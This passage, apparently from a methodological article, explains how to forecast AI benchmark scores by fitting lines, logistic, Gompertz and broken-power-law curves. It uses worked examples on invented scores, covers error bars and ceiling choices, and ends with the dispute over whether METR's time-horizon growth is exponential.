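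All-or-nothing scoring can create a sharp bend, but it does not explain every one. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plots results against prediction loss instead of model size. On tests such as MMLU, performance rose sharply only once loss fell below a certain threshold, whether measured by accuracy, the probability given to the correct choice or the Brier score.

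The blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) accepts much of the argument about scoring but rejects the word "mirage". It compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump increases gradually with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Clearing the hurdle is still a real achievement, and many useful tasks are like it because one wrong step in a long chain of reasoning can ruin the answer. People often don't know how to break such a task into steps before they have solved it, so the smooth underlying measure is hard to find in advance.

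Extrapolating a smooth measure and converting the result back to accuracy may not give a useful forecast. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling* tested smooth measures on a word-unscrambling task, the kind Finnveden had left out of his straight-line forecasts. Edit distance improved with scale at first and then went flat, and it tracked exact-match accuracy poorly. For another smooth measure, the same paper warns that even a perfect forecast would be too noisy to be useful after conversion. This kind of partial credit may not measure the skill. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes a similar point about the whole dispute, which it says depends partly on what a metric shows about mastery of the task.

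### Broken neural scaling laws

If difficulty and scoring can put the bend almost anywhere, a forecaster may prefer a formula with more freedom. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, propose one made of power laws joined end to end. When both axes are logarithmic, their curve looks like a chain of straight segments with rounded corners, which they call breaks. With one break the formula is

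y = a + b · X^(−c₀) · (1 + (X/d₁)^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁)

Here y is usually an error rate, and X is the quantity being scaled, such as compute or training data, rather than its logarithm. The constant a is the error that remains at infinite scale, and b sets the overall level. The rest of the error falls as X^(−c₀) before the break and as X^(−(c₀ + c₁)) after it. The break comes at X = d₁, and a smaller f₁ makes it sharper. Each additional break adds another bracketed factor of the same form, with three more constants.

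The broken law reduces to a logistic curve when a and c₀ are 0 and b and c₁f₁ are 1, which makes accuracy (1 − y) exactly a logistic function of log X. In a logistic curve, the remaining error near the top shrinks at the same rate as accuracy grew near the bottom. The broken law doesn't require these rates to match, so a model family's accuracy can rise quickly from chance and still approach the ceiling slowly.

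Caballero and colleagues compared their formula with four rivals by fitting each to results at smaller scales and checking its predictions at larger ones. Theirs predicted best on 69 percent of 72 image-classification tasks and on 75 percent of 20 language tasks. The most relevant rival, which they call M4, includes the logistic curve as a special case. It predicted best on 14 percent of the image tasks and on none of the language tasks.

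This is decent evidence that the broken law extrapolates well, but it is weaker evidence about benchmark forecasts than the percentages suggest. Only ten of the language results concern benchmark questions. They come from five BIG-bench tasks with one or two examples in the prompt, and the broken law won seven of the ten. Some margins were tiny. On one data-cleaning task, the broken law's typical error was 0.0064 and M4's was 0.0067. All ten used one model size, 262 million parameters, and varied the amount of training data. The comparison also leaves out the plain logistic curve. M4 has an extra constant, which can make a fit to noisy data less reliable, so M4's poor results do not prove that the plain logistic curve would have done as badly.

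Caballero and colleagues also tested the formula on the GPT-3 scores that Finnveden used. They fitted it to the seven smaller models and predicted the score of the largest, which has about 13 times as many parameters as the next one down. They show several tasks where this worked. For many others, they say, scores varied so much between training runs that a good extrapolation would need considerably more than seven points. Even with one break the formula has six constants, so seven points leave very little data to check it against.

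Their experiment on four-digit addition tested the formula under much better conditions. They trained small models on different numbers of examples and averaged more than 1,000 training runs at each size. The break came at about 415 examples, but they could predict the rest of the curve only with points from at least 720. In a simulation without noise, they still needed points up to 415. According to the interview *Ethan Caballero on Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero also says that the method needs enough training runs near a break, and that the forecast is good only until the next sharp one. The usual fit also produces a single best curve. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that most methods in this field do the same, so a forecaster cannot tell how far the other plausible curves diverge.

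Caballero, the reader who urged Finnveden to replace his sigmoids, claimed that broken neural scaling laws accurately extrapolate the performance of neural networks and that sigmoids do not. Finnveden skimmed the paper and replied with a rough version of the method, which was to plot the gap between the score and its maximum on logarithmic axes, find the last stretch that looks straight, and extend it. He worried that benchmark scores were much too noisy for a line drawn through the last few points, and suggested that it might be more practical to fit a power law to all scores above about 50 percent.

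The four invented models show how much noise affects the forecast. The practical version would use only the scores of 50 and 60 percent. Between them the error falls from 50 to 40 percent, a drop of one fifth per order of magnitude. At that rate, accuracy reaches 95 percent after 9.3 more orders of magnitude. If the last model had scored 62 percent, the forecast would be 7.4 orders of magnitude, and if it had scored 58 percent, it would be 12.2. Random variation of two points is normal for a test of 600 questions. That range of 4.8 orders of magnitude is nearly twice the gap between the original straight line and the logistic curve. The method cannot be used on DROP, because GPT-3's scores were all below 50 percent.

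Caballero answered by pointing to the paper's advice on fitting, which is to hold back the last few points, try different numbers of breaks and keep the number that best predicts the held-back scores. The paper also suggests dropping early points that lie before a sharp break, and choosing the cut-off in the same way. This is sensible with dozens of training runs, but with eight models there are hardly any points to hold back.

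Finnveden did find one implication of the method plausible. If broken laws predict better, then the speed at which models move away from chance is a poor guide to how fast they will close the last part of the gap to the maximum. The invented test with a group of very hard questions behaves this way, since the bottom half of its curve looks almost the same as the plain bell's. A logistic fit rules this out, because a single steepness k governs both ends of the curve.

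## Fitting a line and an S-curve to the same scores

Five invented language models share one recipe and differ only in training compute. On an invented benchmark of 500 questions with open answers, their normalised accuracies are 0.08, 0.13, 0.24, 0.36 and 0.52, at 10^20, 10^21, 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. A straight line, a logistic curve and a Gompertz curve all pass within 4 percentage points of every score. But the line reaches 99 percent at about 10^28.5 FLOP, the logistic curve at 10^31.1 and the Gompertz curve at 10^36.5. The line and the Gompertz curve therefore differ by eight orders of magnitude, or more than 11 years if compute grows fivefold a year.

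### The three fits, step by step

Let x be the number of orders of magnitude above 10^20, so the models sit at x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. For the line p = a + bx, least squares picks the a and b that make the sum of the squared vertical distances to the scores as small as possible. The mean of x is 2 and the mean accuracy is 0.266, so

b = Σ(x − 2)p / Σ(x − 2)² = (−0.16 − 0.13 + 0 + 0.36 + 1.04) / 10 = 0.111

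a = 0.266 − 2 × 0.111 = 0.044

The line rises 11.1 percentage points per order of magnitude of compute. It reaches 90 percent accuracy at x = (0.90 − 0.044)/0.111 = 7.7, which is 10^27.7 FLOP.

Fitting either S-curve takes the extra step of transforming the scores so that the curve becomes a straight line. The logit does this for the logistic curve, and −ln(−ln p), which equals k(x − m), does it for a Gompertz curve with a ceiling of 1.

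| Compute (FLOP) | Accuracy | Logit | −ln(−ln p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 0.08 | −2.442 | −0.927 |
| 10^21 | 0.13 | −1.901 | −0.713 |
| 10^22 | 0.24 | −1.153 | −0.356 |
| 10^23 | 0.36 | −0.575 | −0.021 |
| 10^24 | 0.52 | 0.080 | 0.425 |

The same least-squares formulas apply to the transformed columns. The logits have a mean of −1.198 and a slope of 6.370/10 = 0.637, so the intercept is −1.198 − 2 × 0.637 = −2.472. The midpoint m is 2.472/0.637 = 3.9, or 10^23.9 FLOP, just below the largest model's compute. The logit of 0.90 is 2.197, so the curve reaches 0.90 at x = (2.197 + 2.472)/0.637 = 7.3.

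The Gompertz column has a mean of −0.318, a slope of 0.3394 and an intercept of −0.997. This curve bends at x = 2.9. At 90 percent the transformed value is 2.250, so x = (2.250 + 0.997)/0.3394 = 9.6. Repeating the last step for the other milestones gives:

| Milestone | Line | Logistic | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10^27.7 | 10^27.3 | 10^29.6 |
| 95% | 10^28.2 | 10^28.5 | 10^31.7 |
| 99% | 10^28.5 | 10^31.1 | 10^36.5 |

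The logistic curve reaches 90 percent before the line because, at the largest model, it rises by about 16 points per order of magnitude, compared with 11 for the line. The curve then slows, and the line reaches 95 percent first.

### Residuals and sampling error

A residual is the observed score minus the fitted one. Whether it counts as large depends on how precisely the benchmark measures accuracy. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool. The standard error of an accuracy p on n independent questions is then √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 2 percentage points for most of the invented scores.

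| Compute (FLOP) | Line | Logistic | Gompertz | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | +3.6 | +0.2 | +1.4 | 1.2 |
| 10^21 | −2.5 | −0.8 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10^22 | −2.6 | +0.8 | −1.3 | 1.9 |
| 10^23 | −1.7 | −0.3 | −1.6 | 2.1 |
| 10^24 | +3.2 | +0.1 | +2.2 | 2.2 |

The logistic curve fits best, but the Gompertz residuals are about the size that sampling error would produce. If the Gompertz curve were correct, a fit at least this poor would occur about one time in four.

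The line fits worse than the S-curve. Its residuals are positive at both ends and negative in the middle, as they would be if the scores bent upward. If accuracy rose in a straight line and sampling were the only source of error, a misfit this large would occur about three times in a thousand. On a four-option test, the same misfit would be much weaker evidence against a line. Normalising divides both the score and its standard error by 0.75, and scores near chance are noisier even before that, so all five standard errors would be close to 3 points. A misfit this large would then occur almost one time in five.

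Even if the upward bend is real, it only describes accuracies between 8 and 52 percent. A forecaster could follow the fitted logistic curve up to the largest model, then continue in a straight line at the same slope. This hybrid has exactly the same five residuals as the logistic curve, but it reaches 99 percent at 10^27.0 FLOP instead of 10^31.1. Statistics computed from those residuals therefore can't be used to choose between them. A forecaster who prefers the logistic curve above 52 percent needs another reason, such as a belief about how difficult the remaining questions are.

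The standard errors may also be too small, since questions often come in groups. DROP's 9,622 questions are about only 588 passages of text, and a model that misreads a passage tends to get several questions wrong. For real DROP scores, Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 points when ignoring the groups and 1.34 when accounting for them. That is about three times as large, the same increase as from having a ninth as many independent questions. Correcting for groups is unreliable when there are few of them. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) reports that the usual corrections give standard errors that are too small for benchmarks with only two to ten sources, and instead uses an estimate of the variation between sources from earlier results.

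### Logit regression, nonlinear least squares or a likelihood

Logit regression can be done in a spreadsheet, but it weights every logit equally. On 500 questions, the standard error of the logit is 0.16 at 8 percent accuracy and 0.09 at 52 percent. The value at 8 percent is the least reliable of the five, yet it has the most influence on the slope because it is at the end of the range.

Nonlinear least squares fits the untransformed scores, searching for the curve with the smallest sum of squared residuals in percentage points because no formula gives it directly. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) uses this method to fit a sigmoid relating loss to accuracy, with a standard routine from the SciPy software library, because the fitting problem is not convex. In such a problem, the search can settle on a curve that fits better than similar curves but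 is not the best overall. Starting the search from several places helps, and the logit regression provides a good first guess. The paper fits the sigmoid to about 1,400 checkpoints (saved states of models during training), after smoothing each run with a moving average over five checkpoints. Neighbouring checkpoints of one run are nearly the same model, so these 1,400 provide far less information than 1,400 separately trained models would.

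A binomial likelihood works with the number of correct answers r, which for the invented models is 40, 65, 120, 180 and 260 out of n = 500. It picks the curve that makes those counts most probable, by maximising

Σ [r ln p + (n − r) ln(1 − p)]

where p is the curve's value at each model. This is ordinary logistic regression, and it gives each score the weight that its sampling error warrants. Warton and Hui (2011), in *The arcsine is asinine*, recommend it to ecologists for data of this kind, since it detects real effects more often than regression on transformed proportions does. On a multiple-choice test the counts must be raw correct answers, and the formula for p has to include the guessing floor.

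All three methods put the invented milestones at 10^27.3 and 10^31.1 FLOP because the logistic curve fits these scores well. If the smallest model had answered 30 questions correctly instead of 40, the methods would disagree, with logit regression putting the 99 percent milestone at 10^30.4 FLOP, the likelihood at 10^30.6 and nonlinear least squares at 10^30.8. All three estimates would be lower than before because a worse score for the smallest model makes the whole curve steeper.

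The likelihood attributes all the scatter around the curve to the sampling of questions, but real models also differ in data, tuning and luck. Warton and Hui advise checking for such extra variation and, where it exists, adding a random effect, which here lets each model sit somewhat above or below the curve. Without that term, a benchmark with 10,000 questions produces tiny error bars around the curve even when the models' scores lie several points away from it.

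### Scores near 0 and near 1

The logit of 0 or 1 is infinite, so logit regression fails if any model gets every question wrong or every question right. A common fix, the empirical logit, adds half a question to both the right and wrong counts, giving ln((r + 0.5)/(n − r + 0.5)) for r right answers out of n. A perfect score on 500 questions then becomes 6.9, the logit of 99.9 percent. According to the blog post *flattened logistic regression vs* (2016), Donnelly and Verkuilen's *Empirical logit analysis is not logistic regression* criticises this method for biasing estimates of proportions towards 50 percent. In a forecast, this bias flattens the curve at both ends and pushes back the predicted dates of high-accuracy milestones. A likelihood can be computed for counts of 0 and 500 without any adjustment.

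Scores just below the maximum cause trouble too. In logit regression, going from 490 to 495 correct answers raises the logit by 0.70, which is more than the invented logistic curve gains from a tenfold increase in compute. Nonlinear least squares gives little weight to the same difference because it is only one percentage point, so its forecasts for the high milestones may be far off even though its residuals look fine.

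The usual formula for error bars gives a standard error of zero for a perfect score, which wrongly implies that the model's true accuracy is certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests in which the true accuracy was known and found that the usual 95 percent intervals contained it only 92.5 percent of the time with 100 questions. They recommend either the Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, or a Bayesian interval that initially treats every accuracy as equally likely. A perfect score on a 500-question test such as SWE-bench Verified gives a Wilson interval of 99.2 to 100 percent, barely enough to show that the model's accuracy is above 99 percent.

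### All models or only record-setters

The invented models form a tidy series, but a public leaderboard mixes strong and weak models of every size. A forecaster who wants to know when any model will pass 90 percent may prefer to fit only the best models. Pimpale and colleagues define a model as on the frontier if no earlier model scores higher or, when compute is on the axis, if no model with less compute scores higher.

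Fitting only record-setting models biases the fit towards lucky scores. Suppose five models with a true accuracy of 52 percent had been trained at 10^24 FLOP. If their sampling errors were independent, the best of the five would score 2.6 points too high on average. Replacing 52 percent with 54.6 percent moves the logistic curve's 99 percent milestone from 10^31.1 to 10^30.8 FLOP, and the line's 90 percent milestone from 10^27.7 to 10^27.4 FLOP. These shifts are small, but the bias grows with the number of models at a given scale. The selection also drops every score below the previous best, so the remaining points make progress look smoother than it was.

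Pimpale and colleagues use only frontier models for the step that needs this restriction, fitting a straight line to predict a general capability rating from the release date. They use all models to fit the sigmoid that converts this rating into a benchmark score, because they expect strong and weak models to follow the same relation between the two. The sigmoid is therefore fitted to many more points than the line.

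Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, fit the 98th percentile of scores, the level that 98 percent of models with a given training compute do not exceed. They chose this over record scores because they found outliers in every model family. Their fitting rule penalises a curve 49 times as heavily for passing below a score as for passing the same distance above it, so the fitted curve lies near the top of the scores. They fitted a sigmoid, including its floor and ceiling, to models from one period and tested it on models from the next, on six benchmarks. The share of new models under the curve differed from 98 percent by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 2.4 for a more flexible curve and 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

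This supports the sigmoid as a description of what is attainable within the range of compute that the earlier models covered. Zhang and colleagues did not score predictions outside that range, so they did not test extrapolation. The method also needs a lot of data. Zhang and colleagues had thousands of models, but with fifty, only one would be expected to lie above the curve.

### A fixed or a fitted ceiling

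The fits in the invented example all assumed that a model could reach 100 percent. A forecaster can set a different ceiling, c, by regressing ln(p/(c − p)) on x. With c = 0.95, the logistic curve reaches 90 percent at 10^28.2 FLOP instead of 10^27.3, and with c = 0.80 it never reaches 90 percent. Yet all three curves stay within 1.1 percentage points of every score, well inside the sampling error.

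Letting the software choose the ceiling c therefore makes the forecast depend on tiny features of the data. Cheng and colleagues left the ceiling free when they fitted sigmoids to scores from reinforcement learning. For one model on the programming test LiveCodeBench, the same scores gave a ceiling of 48.5 percent with compute measured in GPU-hours and 38.0 percent with compute measured in training steps. For another model on the same test, the fit to the first 200 steps put the ceiling at 100 percent, the highest value they allowed, and the midpoint at about step 20,000. They call that midpoint weakly identified, meaning that very different values would fit about as well.

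A fitted ceiling is more believable when the scores have already begun to level off. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* describes a run of 100,000 GPU-hours whose accuracy flattened near 65 percent. Fitting the ceiling, steepness and midpoint together proved difficult, so the team tried every ceiling from 45 to 80 percent in half-point steps, combined each with 100 midpoints, fitted the steepness for each pair and kept the best result. Fitted this way to the first half of the run, the S-curve had a ceiling of 64.5 percent. A power law fitted to the same scores had a ceiling of 100 percent, or 74 percent after the team dropped more of the early scores. Across three repeats of a smaller training run, the S-curve's ceiling varied by at most 1.5 points. That is impressively stable, but the team had about 75 scores along a single run, many of them from the part where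 the curve was flattening.

With five scores, none above 52 percent, it is safer to fix the ceiling than to estimate it from the scores, and to show the forecast for several ceiling values. Those values should come from outside the fit, for example from an audit of the answer key. Pimpale and colleagues fix the ceiling at 1 for most benchmarks. For RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks on which scores can exceed 1, they use 1.67, based on its developers' estimates of the best achievable results.

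### Reporting the uncertainty

A forecast of 10^31.1 FLOP needs a range around it, and resampling is the usual way to get one. The forecaster draws 500 questions at random from the benchmark's 500, with replacement, so some questions appear more than once and others not at all. The forecaster then rescores every model on that draw and refits the curve to get a new milestone. Repeating this several thousand times gives a distribution of milestones. Each draw should be the same for all the models, because a draw of easy questions raises all their scores together. If the questions come in groups, the forecaster should draw whole groups.

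Without results for individual questions, a forecaster can simulate new counts of correct answers from the published accuracies. A standard approximation to that procedure, Fieller's method, gives these 95 percent intervals for the invented models:

| Curve | 90% milestone | 99% milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 10^27.1 to 10^28.4 | 10^27.9 to 10^29.3 |
| Logistic | 10^26.8 to 10^28.0 | 10^30.1 to 10^32.3 |
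| Gompertz | 10^28.8 to 10^30.6 | 10^35.0 to 10^38.4 |

The three intervals for 99 percent do not overlap. Each reflects noise in the scores but not uncertainty about the shape of the curve, so a forecaster who reports only the logistic interval leaves out the larger source of uncertainty.

Resampling models instead of questions also captures differences between models, if there are enough models. With five models, only 126 different resamples are possible, and about a third of random draws omit the largest model. Pimpale and colleagues resampled 10,000 times to get distributions of milestone dates. They caution that the medians of these distributions do not always match the forecasts they made from all the data. Forecasters should state which one they are reporting.

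To account for uncertainty about which curve is right, the forecaster can fit all three curves to every resample and pool the compute estimates for each milestone. With equal weight on each curve, the central 90 percent of the pooled values runs from about 10^27.0 to 10^30.1 FLOP for the 90 percent milestone, and from 10^28.2 to 10^37.4 for the 99 percent milestone. A pooled range is more useful here than an average. For the 99 percent milestone, averaging the three exponents gives 10^32.0 FLOP, which isn't close to any of the three forecasts, while averaging the FLOP themselves gives 10^36.0, because the Gompertz figure is much larger than the other two. If some of the curves have a ceiling below the milestone, the report should give the share of fits that never reach it, because dropping those fits would make the forecast look too early.

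Equal weights are arbitrary. The standard alternative weights each curve by exp(−Δ/2), where Δ is the amount by which its AIC exceeds the lowest. For the invented scores, this gives the logistic curve 86 percent of the weight, the Gompertz curve 14 percent and the line 0.1 percent. On a four-option test with the same normalised scores, the weights would be roughly 63, 31 and 6 percent respectively. With few data points, forecasters often use AICc, which penalises extra parameters more heavily. *The Ignition Index* (2026), which studies how accuracy changes from layer to layer inside a model, uses AICc to compare a line, a four-parameter sigmoid and a sudden step. But with five scores, the AICc penalty is infinite for a three-parameter curve when the noise level counts as a fourth parameter.

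AIC weights favor models that fit well below 52 percent accuracy, although the hybrid curve showed that a good fit there is weak evidence about the top of the curve. These weights can still change the forecast a great deal. The invented models imply a 59 percent chance that 10^28 FLOP is enough for 90 percent accuracy when weighted equally, and an 84 percent chance with AIC weights.

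## Why early scores do not locate the inflection point

A forecaster who fits a logistic curve to low scores estimates its steepness, its midpoint and also its ceiling, unless that is fixed in advance. Low scores usually show fairly well how fast accuracy is growing, but they contain much less information about what will eventually slow the growth, and the midpoint and ceiling both depend on that. Finnveden recognised this problem in GPT-3's scores, so he drew straight lines as well as sigmoids.

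### Growth and damping

The logistic curve is the solution of the growth equation

dy/dx = k · (1 − y/L) · y

where y is the score, x the scale, k the steepness and L the ceiling. The bracket is the damping term described earlier. It stays close to 1 while y is far below L, so the curve begins as an exponential with growth rate k.

Dividing both sides by y gives the proportional growth rate, k(1 − y/L). Plotted against y, this rate is a straight line that falls from k to zero at the ceiling, L. Low scores cover only the start of the line, so estimating the ceiling means extending it a long way. Suppose k is 1 and the ceiling is 100 percent. The true growth rate is then 0.95 at a score of 5 percent and 0.90 at a score of 10 percent. If noise raises the second figure to 0.92, the extended line reaches zero at 163 percent. If noise lowers it to 0.88, the line reaches zero at 73 percent. The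 estimate of k changes by only 2 percent in either case.

*Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, a blog post that preceded the paper by Sandberg and colleagues, compares predicting a sigmoid to telling apart two exponentials with almost equal growth rates. The paper cites a sensitivity analysis of an S-shaped growth model. The analysis found that early data gave information about the growth rate but almost none about the ceiling, and that the reverse was true after the inflection point.

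### Different ceilings, same early scores

Testing more models on more questions would reduce this noise. But Sandberg and colleagues show that some S-curves with different ceilings start out exactly the same, so that even perfect data could not separate them. In place of the logistic curve's damping term they use

H(y) = min(1, 2 − 2y/L)

With this term, damping starts only when the score reaches half the ceiling, L/2, and increases steadily from there. Below L/2 the curve is a pure exponential, and L has no effect on it. The table applies the formula to two invented benchmarks, one with a ceiling of 80 percent and the other with a ceiling of 100 percent. On both, accuracy at first doubles with every tenfold increase in compute.

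| Scale (orders of magnitude) | Accuracy, ceiling 80% | Accuracy, ceiling 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 |
| 4 | 64 | 72 |
| 5 | 75 | 91 |
| 6 | 79 | 98 |

At scale 3, a forecaster has the same four scores on both benchmarks, yet one benchmark reaches 90 percent within two more orders of magnitude and the other never does. Training more models below that scale would not help the forecaster tell them apart. Sandberg and colleagues call a family of curves like this unidentifiable from early data, because different parameter values produce identical data.

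If only logistic curves are considered, three exact scores determine the curve completely, including its inflection point. Sandberg and colleagues consider this certainty spurious. It comes from choosing a logistic curve, and the early scores do not support that choice over the alternatives.

They also simulated an epidemic to show how the problem could arise in practice. A tenth of the population belongs to one group and the rest to another. In one version, 30 percent of the small group and 80 percent of the large group are immune, and everyone who catches the disease becomes infectious after a day. In the other version, 10 percent of the small group and none of the large group are immune, but people in the large group take ten days to become infectious. Total cases are the same in both versions for about 18 days and then diverge sharply. Early cases come mostly from the small group, so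 they contain little information about the large one.

The same can happen on a benchmark with both easy and hard questions. Weak models get their points from the easy questions, so their scores may not depend on how hard the other questions are. The earlier invented test with a group of very hard questions is an example.

### Forecasts made before the bend

Sandberg and colleagues simulated another epidemic and refitted a logistic curve as the case numbers came in. Until the actual inflection point arrived, the fits kept placing it close to the date of the forecast. A forecaster who trusted them would have repeatedly expected the slowdown to begin at any moment.

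Early fits also tend to put the ceiling at about twice the current level, because a logistic curve at its inflection point is at half its ceiling. If the best model scores 30 percent on a benchmark, such a fit would put the ceiling at about 60 percent and predict that no model will ever reach 90 percent. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound, at least where damping grows steadily with the score.

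Constance Crozier ran a simpler simulation for her 2020 blog post *Forecasting s-curves is hard*, which Sandberg and colleagues cite. She picked an S-curve, added random errors to points along it, and refitted the curve as more points became available. The fits were very poor during the exponential phase. They were still wrong in the nearly straight middle section, with more than 40 points, and settled on the right curve only once the points began to level off. Her test was easier than a real forecast because the data came from the type of curve she was fitting.

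*Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) describes a Monte Carlo study in which Modis and Alain Debecker fitted 40,000 logistic curves to simulated data with random errors. When the data covered about half of the fitted curve and each point was uncertain by about 10 percent, the forecast ceiling had an error of plus or minus 20 percent at 95 percent confidence. For a benchmark with a true ceiling of 100 percent, that is a range from 80 to 120 percent, so half the curve is too little to establish whether a score of 90 percent is attainable. To use this estimate, a forecaster must also know how much of the curve the data cover, which cannot be determined from early scores.

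Modis warns that every fitting program is biased towards a low ceiling and that noise makes the bias worse. To compensate, he fits the same data several times with different weights and keeps the highest ceiling, which usually comes from the fit that gives recent data the most weight. His forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18 percent too low ten years later. He attributes this to bad luck, since 18 percent was within the expected error.

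Forecasts of peak oil are a well-known real example. Since the 1950s, forecasters have used S-curves and related bell-shaped curves to predict when world oil production would start to fall. They had plenty of data and good reason to believe in a ceiling, because oil is finite. Yet Sandberg and colleagues show a long series of forecasts that placed the peak in the near future while production kept rising.

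Early fits sometimes work. *EdgeBench* (2026) tracks how the scores of five AI models rise over 12 hours as they learn from working on a task. When scores were averaged over 134 tasks, an S-curve fitted to the early part of each model's record predicted the rest accurately. The error was somewhat larger for GPT-5.4, which may reflect service interruptions. The fits improved as the average included more tasks. Early data can therefore be enough when the noise is low and the chosen curve has the right shape. A benchmark forecaster usually has worse evidence, with only a few scores from separately trained models that differ in data and tuning.

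### What a known ceiling changes

Accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent, and on most benchmarks the highest attainable score is close to that, apart from faulty questions. If we set the maximum at 100 percent, the line in the plot of growth rate against score has to reach zero there, so we only need the scores to estimate where the line starts.

In the fitting example, the first three of the five invented models scored 8, 13 and 24 percent at 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP. With the ceiling fixed at 100 percent, logit regression on these three scores puts the midpoint at 10^23.8 FLOP, close to the 10^23.9 obtained from all five. The 95 percent interval for sampling error runs from 10^23.2 to 10^25.0 FLOP with three models and from 10^23.7 to 10^24.1 with five.

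If the ceiling is not fixed in advance, the same three scores cannot locate the midpoint. They rise by a factor of 1.63 and then by a factor of 1.85, but on a logistic curve with a floor of zero each factor must be smaller than the last, so no such curve passes through them. If the models had instead scored 7, 13 and 22 percent, which are changes of about one standard error, a logistic curve would pass through the scores, with a ceiling of 60 percent and a midpoint at 10^22.7 FLOP. With the ceiling fixed at 100 percent, the same changes move the midpoint only from 10^23.8 to 10^23.9 FLOP.

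But even with a known ceiling, these estimates hold only if the curve is logistic. A Gompertz curve with the same ceiling, fitted to the original three scores, has its inflection point at 10^23.3 FLOP and reaches 90 percent at 10^31.2 FLOP, whereas the logistic curve reaches 90 percent at 10^27.3 FLOP.

Sandberg and colleagues discuss a rule of thumb from work on COVID-19 that a forecast becomes reliable once the curve passes a third of its ceiling. On a benchmark with a ceiling of 100 percent, that would be about 33 percent accuracy. They doubt the rule when the ceiling is itself an estimate, because the work that proposed the rule greatly underestimated the eventual number of cases. They add that even if the ceiling is known from independent evidence, a forecaster may need to know whether the curve is symmetric.

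Knowing the growth rate could also help. Sandberg and colleagues tested this by using five noisy points from before a logistic curve's inflection point to estimate its ceiling, which was 1. Over 500 repetitions, the estimates averaged 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. The improvement is less impressive than it looks because, before seeing any data, they treated every ceiling between 0 and 2 as equally likely, and the average of that range is 1. The noise was also larger than the first three true values, so this starting assumption must have strongly influenced the estimates.

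*Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* recommends a more modest procedure when the ceiling is known. The forecaster extends the exponential, then makes an informed guess about how far the real curve will fall below it. For benchmark scores, the forecaster could base this guess on how hard the remaining questions are.

### The 2026 dispute over METR's time horizon

METR, a research non-profit, tracks AI progress with a measure that has no fixed maximum. It gives models software tasks and records how long each task takes a skilled human. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR finds this by fitting a logistic curve to each model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. The dispute is about a separate curve that describes how horizons have grown from one model to the next.

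METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, which amounts to exponential growth with a doubling time of 207 days between 2019 and 2025. METR also considered other curves in an appendix, and found that linear and hyperbolic ones fitted poorly. A logistic curve looks very similar to an exponential in its early part, so when there is no sign of levelling off, METR considered it "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau". METR thought that curves with more parameters would probably overfit, because there were only 12 leading models to fit them to.

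Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a sigmoid to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. Their formula is

h = γ / (1 + exp(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

where h is the horizon, d the release date and γ the ceiling. They chose the three constants to minimise the mean squared error in h. The fitted curve has its inflection point at 6 June 2025, more than five months before the last model in the data. They present this as a contradiction of METR, which in their account had found inflection points far in the future. The METR appendix quoted above makes no such claim, although Ge and colleagues may have been working from another version of the paper.

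They also fitted a more elaborate model, in which a language model's horizon is its base capability multiplied by a factor for reasoning, the step-by-step working that developers began to train for with OpenAI's o1. Each component could follow a sigmoid, an exponential or a spline (a flexible chain of polynomials). The table gives the errors, with square roots added. They give no unit for the errors, but it can only be minutes because the horizons are at most a few hours.

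| Curve | Mean squared error | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27.37 | 5.2 |
| Base and reasoning, both sigmoids | 203.69 | 14.3 |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18.4 |
| Base and reasoning, both splines | 511.80 | 22.6 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | 2874.67 | 53.6 |

The table is weak evidence for the sigmoid because only the single sigmoid was fitted to minimise the error that the table reports. METR minimised squared error in the logarithm of the horizon, and Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part models to the results on individual tasks. These differences have a large effect. The two-part exponential model in the last row could have matched METR's error, because it becomes METR's single exponential if the reasoning factor has no effect, but its error is more than eight times as large. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fair, that they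 evaluated every curve on the data used to fit it, and that most of their models have more parameters than METR's.

Squared error in minutes also gives the newest models nearly all the weight. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts GPT-4's horizon at 4 minutes. A curve that doubles this to 8 minutes adds 16 to the total squared error, while a curve that misses a three-hour model by only 10 percent adds 324. On a logarithmic scale, the GPT-4 miss would count about 50 times as much as the other.

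Whether a curve has an inflection point depends on the choice of axis. The logarithm of a logistic curve has none, because its slope falls throughout. On METR's logarithmic chart, the sigmoid of Ge and colleagues therefore flattens from the start, with no inflection point in June 2025.

A small error in one recent horizon can make exponential growth look as if it is slowing. Three models released at equal intervals with horizons of 40, 80 and 160 minutes would lie exactly on an exponential. If METR had measured the third at 130 minutes instead, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 213 minutes would pass through all three points. Its inflection point would lie about halfway between the second and third releases, so the slowdown would appear to have started already. The next model would have a horizon of 171 minutes on the logistic curve and 320 on the exponential. The assumed error is less than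 20 percent, while METR (2026) says its confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction.

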